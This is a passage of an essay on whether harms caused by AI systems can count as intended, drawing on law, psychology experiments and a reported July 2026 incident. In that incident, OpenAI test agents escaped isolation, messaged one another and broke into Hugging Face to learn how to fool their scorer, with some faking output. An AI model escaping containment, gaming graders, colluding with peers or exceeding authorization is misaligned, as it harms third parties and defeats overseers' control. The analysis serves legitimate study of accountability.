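The owner has a better argument, which is that the robot ignored the rotten fruit he had smeared on his rival's coat. *Michael* counts against him to some extent, since the boy also knew nothing of the mother's plan and acted for his own reasons. But the mother's poison did kill the baby, while the owner's fruit had no effect. How far this difference helps him depends on how closely events must match a plan, which is the old problem of deviant chains. It doesn't depend on whether the robot is an agent, because he could make the same argument if he had set a spring trap for his rival and a wiring fault had made it close on a stranger.

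### What designers control

The honest designers have no wrongful intention for the robot to carry, but they may have controlled what it did. Varying the CoinRun levels changed what the agents learned to pursue. If designers can shape a learned goal, they may seem to control the harm as well.

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo asks when programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have enough causal control over a harm to be criminally responsible for it. Legal systems require more than that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, because too many acts meet that condition. For reckless and negligent crimes, the test under the Model Penal Code is whether the result was within the risk the defendant knew about or should have known about. Under some German theories, the test is whether the act created or increased a risk that the law was meant to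 prevent.

Bo draws two conditions from such tests. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job. If both conditions hold, Bo argues, being away from the scene does not excuse the programmer, because a programmer's control begins in the design stage and continues while other people use the system. Prosecutors do not always trace responsibility back to that stage. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber in March 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board later found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television at the time, but prosecutors charged the driver.

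Bo is more cautious about systems that learn. Bo thinks a programmer arguably cannot foresee mistakes that result from other people mislabeling the training data. If a deep learning system causes harm after learning from real data, a court has to decide whether the programmer could have foreseen that specific risk or whether the harm came from an unforeseeable interaction with the environment. Bo also defines a programmer as someone who writes programs that instruct computers. That definition fits the people who wrote the sorting robot's reward function, but nobody wrote the goal the robot learned, "compact red things".

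The two conditions still work reasonably well for the robot. Its designers chose the crates and could see the tags, so they are worse placed than a programmer who receives bad labels from a contractor. Bo says the causal link to the programmer breaks when a pedestrian unforeseeably slips and falls in front of a car that is obeying the traffic rules. Wearing a red jacket in a warehouse, by contrast, is ordinary behavior.

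However, this is control over a risk. The designers could have made the accident much less likely by mixing the tags, but they could not choose whom the robot would injure, or when. Their control over the goal was also rough, because a little variation in training can leave the wrong goal in place, as it did in the maze with the cheese. People can also fail to prevent a harm without intending it, as when a landlord who controls the heating forgets about the pipes and lets them freeze. The designers' control over the training is therefore no evidence that they intended the injury.

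Someone could use the same control to cause harm. Suppose one of the designers wants to injure a colleague who always wears red. She leaves the reward function unchanged but orders red tags for all the spoiled crates because she has read about agents that follow color. The robot learns to compact red things, and when it starts work it injures her colleague.

She intended the injury, and it happened the way she planned. If her colleague had always worn blue, she would have ordered blue tags, so the sensitivity test gives the same result. She could not be sure that the robot would learn what she wanted, but Stringer could not be sure of Omar either. So a person's intention can reach the victim through a learned goal that nobody wrote down.

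The network inside her robot could have exactly the same weights as the one that honest designers produced by accident. Examining the machine would then not reveal whether a person had intended the harm, so investigators would have to find out who ordered the tags and why. The two robots resemble Paul's two gardeners, who pumped the same poisoned water with different intentions.

### Attributing the system's conduct to people

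A court might also start from what the system did and ask whose conduct it was. Gervais and Nay argue that the law can do this without settling whether machines have minds, because legal intent has never simply meant what was going on in someone's head. They say it serves several purposes. In contract law, it separates binding agreements from other talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed that he had signed away his farm as a joke, and the court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. In criminal law, intent helps sort offenders by how much they are to blame. Courts usually infer it from the circumstances, and they convict companies by combining what different employees knew.

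Electronic contracting is a close precedent for AI. American statutes allow software to make a contract without any human reviewing it. The company's decision to use the software for transactions supplies the necessary intent, so the company can be bound by terms that none of its employees has read.

Gervais and Nay would extend this approach by having courts attribute a system's conduct to people through existing law, such as the rules that make employers liable for their employees' acts. Because a court would apply their list of factors to one legal rule at a time, a program's conduct might count as intentional for deciding whether a contract exists but not for deciding whether someone committed murder.

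This works well for contracts because a company that deploys a purchasing program wants it to make purchases. Each deal falls under that general intention, even if its terms surprise the company. The sorting robot's deployer also had a general intention, that the robot should compact spoiled crates, but injuring a person does not fall under it. The contract rule also protects people who reasonably relied on an appearance of agreement, as the buyer of Zehmer's farm did, but the person in the red jacket was not relying on one.

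The comparison with criminal law has a different weakness. When a jury infers from a man's careful aim that he meant to kill, it uses his conduct as evidence of his own state of mind. The robot's steady pursuit of red things is evidence of what the robot was after, but it is very little evidence of what the designers wanted. A court could still hold the designers responsible for the robot's conduct. If it also called the injury intentional, the word would no longer imply that anybody meant to hurt someone, and much of the blame it usually carries would be undeserved.

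Combining what employees know is more promising than questioning each one separately. Suppose one employee knows that every spoiled crate in training had a red tag, another knows that networks often pick up such shortcuts, and a third knows that the night shift wears red. None of them sees the danger, but a court could find that the company knew enough to see it. That would still show only that the company knew about a risk, not that its purpose was to injure someone. Gervais and Nay seem to recognize this limit. They warn against reducing criminal fault to strict liability, and for criminal law they recommend the targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offenses.

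Mukherjee and Chang use a system's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care its makers took, and they trace each of these back to human choices. They worry that a system's autonomy will shield people from liability. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for something lawful, and the agents that did the copying cannot be sued.

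Their method is most reliable when the feature is a human choice. A court can learn something about how careful a robot's makers were from an emergency stop that does not work. But nobody chooses a misgeneralized goal, so a system's goal-directedness is a poor stand-in for intent in such cases.

### Whether a stronger agent means a weaker human intention

One might think that the more a system counts as an agent with its own intentions, the less its harms can be something a human did intentionally. On that view, using a test like that of Ward and colleagues to show that the robot had intentions would also help the hostile owner's defense.

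The legal cases do not support this. Saunders's wife intended to give her daughter some apple, but her husband was still guilty of murder. The legal question is whether the intermediary knew about the harm and freely chose it.

| In the middle | Has an aim | Knows about the harm | Could refuse for a good reason | First person's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun | No | No | No | Still counts |
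| A dog set on the victim | Yes | Hardly | No | Still counts |
| Saunders's wife | Yes | No | Yes, if she had known | Still counts |
| The robot that goes for red things | Perhaps | No | No | Still counts |
| A robot that knocks someone down to protect its plan | Perhaps | In its own model, yes | No | Probably still counts |
| Omar | Yes | Yes | Yes | The chain breaks, in law |

The robot that knocks someone down deserves the closest attention, because a system that foresees an injury and uses it as a means is less ignorant than Saunders's wife. But it does not understand why injuring people is wrong, and it could not give up its goal for that reason. It is more like a trained attack dog with a very good memory than like Omar, and a man who sends such a dog is still responsible for the injury.

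Suppose a later system understands that it is hurting a person, is able to refuse because that is wrong, and goes ahead anyway. Its choice might then break the chain as Omar's did. But if the law treated the system as a person, someone who had encouraged or helped it might still be guilty. The common law makes accomplices guilty of the other person's crime, although it does not usually treat them as having committed it themselves. And if Blomberg is right about Stringer, a person who deliberately set such a system on a victim could be as much to blame as someone who used a gun.

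So the tempting thought is partly true, but only about who did the harm. If another free agent chose to injure the rival, it is harder to say that the owner injured him, but no harder to say that the owner intended the injury or is to blame for it. Two people can intend the same death, as Stringer and Omar did, and the fact that one intends it does not mean the other intends it any less.

The law has also sometimes held one person liable for the acts of another who had a person's full abilities. Under Roman law, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, slaves had no legal personality but could trade with a fund that their master gave them. The master was fully liable for a deal that he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Slaves had intentions of their own, but the law could make a master pay for their deals without supposing that he had intended each one.

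*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that someone who deliberates for another person can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of what that person does. On this view, an owner who ordered a capable system to injure his rival could be accountable for that purpose. But the view does not extend to a goal like "compact red things", because the designers had chosen spoiled crates as the target, and the robot's goal came from a pattern in the tags that nobody had deliberated about.

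Whether the robot is an agent therefore makes little difference to what the honest designers intended, since they never intended to injure anyone. It may make a difference to how careful they should have been. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person can also be partly to blame for recklessly or negligently causing someone else's free wrongdoing. People who release a system that can find its own ways of reaching a goal have more to check than people who sell a hammer. If the system's independence relieved them of blame, nobody would have wronged the person in the red jacket, just as nobody wrongs a person hit by a falling tree, and a company could reduce its responsibility by making its machines harder to control.

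## What experiments and the incidents of 2026 show

Juries decide questions of cause, blame and intention largely by common sense, so it matters how ordinary people judge harm done through an AI system. Psychologists have begun to study these judgments using invented cases. A real case arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

### Whom people blame when an AI robs a bank

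*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about someone hacking hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, with losses in the millions. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

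In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. The second study, with about 160 people, compared this story with two others. In one, Brown told the AI to hack the bank. In the other, he only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI, which had come to value influence, decided to get rich for its own purposes.

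The other three studies also had about 160 participants each. Carro and Lagnado first swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. They then added the company that had developed the AI. Finally, they split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a program that carried it out. The table gives the mean ratings for cause and blame, in that order.

| Story (study) | Human | AI | Developer |
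|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (1) | 42, 45 | 80, 78 | |
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out (2) | 82, 87 | 62, 47 | |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (2) | 51, 50 | 80, 74 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack (2) | 48, 49 | 78, 73 | |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out (3) | 84, 87 | 56, 57 | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack (3) | 93, 94 | 27, 26 | |
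| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer never tested it for this (4) | 38, 36 | 73, 68 | 82, 82 |
| Human asks for money, two-part AI chooses to hack (5) | 25, 28 | Planner 69, 70; program 78, 79 | |

When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. In an earlier experiment with humans in both roles, participants had mostly treated the one who carried out the order as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as less free to refuse. When the instructions left the method open, most of the blame went to whoever chose to hack, but a human was rated 94 for blame and the AI 74.

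The story in which the AI chooses its own goal comes closest to goal misgeneralization, because nobody asked the AI to seek influence. In the story where Brown asks for money, the AI finds a criminal way to do what he literally said, which is more like specification gaming. People rated the AI almost the same in both. They also gave Brown 49 for blame when he had only talked about his ambitions. Few of them can have thought he intended a robbery, so a middling blame score is poor evidence of a judgment about intention.

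The same caution applies to the developer's scores. In one version of the fourth study, the company had never run the security tests that might have revealed the danger. Nothing in the story suggests that it wanted the losses, but people gave it 82 for both cause and blame. In the other version, Brown ordered the hack, and the company had released the AI to stay ahead of competitors even though tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. People rated the developer much the same in both versions, but the law would probably treat the company that ignored its test results as reckless and the one that never ran the tests as negligent at most.

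Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user who had only asked for money, but it had little effect on the AI's. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the results count against a responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. That is a fair description of how people assign responsibility, but Matthias claimed that blaming anyone for such a harm would be unjust, and a survey can't refute that.

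Participants in the five studies were not asked whether anyone had intended the losses. About a quarter of the written explanations in the first study mentioned intent or foreseeability, but that figure combines the two. The stories also told participants that the AI had taken the initiative and made its own decision, so the studies can't show whether people would judge a real system the same way. Carro and Lagnado add that the results may not hold in other countries or for decisions made outside a survey.

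In a 2024 study, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. The poisoned apple case shows that the law does not assign blame this way, but jurors might.

### Unplanned routes and unwanted effects

Psychologists have studied judgments about deviant causal chains mainly in cases where one human harms another. In 2003 David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom reported that people blame someone less when he causes the harm he intended, but by a route he didn't plan. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, asked whether people call such results intentional. In their example, a gunman's hand slips as he fires, but the bullet ricochets off a rock and hits his target anyway. People were more willing to call a deviant result intentional when the aim was immoral than when it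 was morally neutral, even in quite absurd cases.

If so, how people judge the route depends partly on what they think of the person. This could matter in the case of the owner who smeared rotten fruit on his rival's coat, where the robot found the rival by his red scarf instead. Jurors who knew the owner wanted the man hurt might more readily call the injury intentional than they would a lucky success with an innocent aim. These experiments have little bearing on the honest designers, who had no immoral aim and did not get the result they wanted.

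Other research bears more directly on designers. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a new program because it will make money. He knows it will harm the environment and doesn't care. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, most said he did not help it intentionally. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews this work alongside other research on moral judgment and reports that blame falls sharply when a harm seems beyond a person's control.

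Knobe's result conflicts with the definition under which the dentist foresees her patient's pain without intending it. In ordinary usage, a company might count as injuring people intentionally if it knew its robot would injure them and released it without caring. The designers who overlooked the red tags differ from the chairman because they did not know their robot would cause harm. But the high scores for the developer in the bank story suggest that people would not be lenient with the designers just because they could not control what the robot learned. Carro and Lagnado think participants may have assumed that humans keep ultimate control over AI systems, but the study did not measure this.

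### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

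The agents found ways onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained extensive access to its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

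Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the models' actions. In its technical report, OpenAI called them unintended and a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. The statement is about what the company wanted and leaves open what the models were trying to do.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test and might not even have considered this cheating. OpenAI had said by then that the agents were not acting with malicious intent. A month later, Wijk and colleagues gave a different account. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They seem to have attacked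 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one that reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted the word "GO", which it took for authorization. Some refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that joined thought the attack would help the group's research into cheating, and that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

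Unlike the sorting robot, which had no idea that it was injuring a person, these agents represented what they were doing as entry into a stranger's computers, and some represented it as wrong. They also went through something like Ward and colleagues' test of a guaranteed result, because many of them already had the flag and carried on. The flag was therefore not all they were after, and they behaved as if they wanted the scorer to accept it. If that was their whole aim, we would expect them to leave Hugging Face alone once they were sure of a pass, but nobody ran that experiment.

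Some agents do not fit this explanation, because they volunteered for trials that would probably make them fail their own tasks. They did so because the results would help the others, so they can't have been pursuing only their own scores. On either explanation, breaking into Hugging Face was a means to something the agents were pursuing, and an agent intends what it uses as a means. The agents did not seek damage to the company as an end or use it as a means. Fortune reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

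This conclusion rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, although their behavior agrees with it. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say such agents are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked some output, though only in small trials as far as the investigators could see. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact anything that was not public.

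### Whether the agents had a misgeneralized goal

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behavior: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. Part of its explanation resembles goal misgeneralization, although it did not conclude that the models had a misgeneralized goal. In some of its training, agents can delegate work to each other and discuss it. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from this training to settings where agents were supposed to work alone. A habit of cooperating would have been correct in that training but wrong in those settings.

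The cheating is harder to classify. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI says may have contributed to what happened in July. If cheating earned reward in training, the reward was flawed and the agents learned specification gaming. They then carried it into a test where it earned nothing, which looks more like goal misgeneralization. The system may have had both problems.

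The agents' circumstances may also explain much of the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If the model had a fixed desire to beat the scorer, this change should not have reduced the rate so much. But the model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained to cheat also appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, so a learned goal can depend on the setting.

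To show that a goal had misgeneralized, investigators would need to know what training rewarded and which goals it failed to distinguish. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behavior arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, and they did not check the company's claims about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for inquiries into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a plausible interpretation of the unauthorized communication, but a less obvious interpretation of the cheating.

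### Laws that punish intentional access

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the Act when an autonomous agent breaks in. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue* (2026), several law firms told their clients that no court had yet considered how to determine intent in such a case.

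An article on the legal website Above the Law treats the question as easier. It argues that the models plainly meant to get into Hugging Face's systems, and that the statute requires only intent, not malice. This seems right about the models. But a court can't convict a model, so prosecutors would still have to connect the models' purpose to a person or company.

A federal appeals court had meanwhile made that harder. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorize this and sued in November 2025. A district court ordered a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it in 2026. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court reasoned that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. Cooley's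 *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and the Act, and the judges urged caution about extending an anti-hacking statute to new technologies.

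In the Hugging Face case, no user wanted the access. OpenAI was in effect the agents' user as well as their developer, because it set their tasks, but those tasks did not involve Hugging Face. If the agents cannot be "whoever" and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter those computers, it is hard to name a person who intentionally accessed them. The Amazon ruling does not settle this, because it concerned an assistant that did what its user had asked, and the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

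Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself to thousands of computers and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do damage, holding that the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from other people's computers, so it lacked the intent for which Morris was convicted.

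### Prosecutors and legislators

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had brought criminal charges over the breach by mid-October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun pursuing the matter civilly. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that when he subpoenaed the company, he said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even in testing. A company can breach this duty to prevent attacks without wanting one to happen. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* adds that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight.

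California sued OpenAI in mid-November. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported the state's claim that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, adds the state's allegations that OpenAI deliberately tested risky models in an unsafe environment, that the danger was foreseeable, and that the company misled the public about its safety measures. On this account, OpenAI's deliberate act was running the test, and the state does not need to claim that anyone at the company wanted Hugging Face attacked.

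OpenAI's own technical report partly supports the claim about warnings. An internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to a test whose agents were using an internal service in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Early in July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over that service. It repaired the service and resumed the tests within days. The company says the leaders who handled the July problem did not understand the significance of the messages. The sorting robot's designers had no such warnings, so OpenAI is more open than they are to a charge of recklessness or negligence, but no more open to one of intending the result.

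Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026) reported that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation on November 18 into OpenAI and other AI companies, over signs that AI agents had entered banks' networks without permission. Mayes said the investigation would gather evidence before any decision on charges. If the report is accurate, prosecutors may soon face a case like the bank story, in which Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer more than the AI.

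Legislators and lawyers have not agreed on whether existing law is enough. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found them weighing the 1986 Act, consumer protection rules and new federal legislation, with no clear answer under current law. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". In Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm of this kind should be an offense. Such an offense would not require anyone to have intended a break-in.
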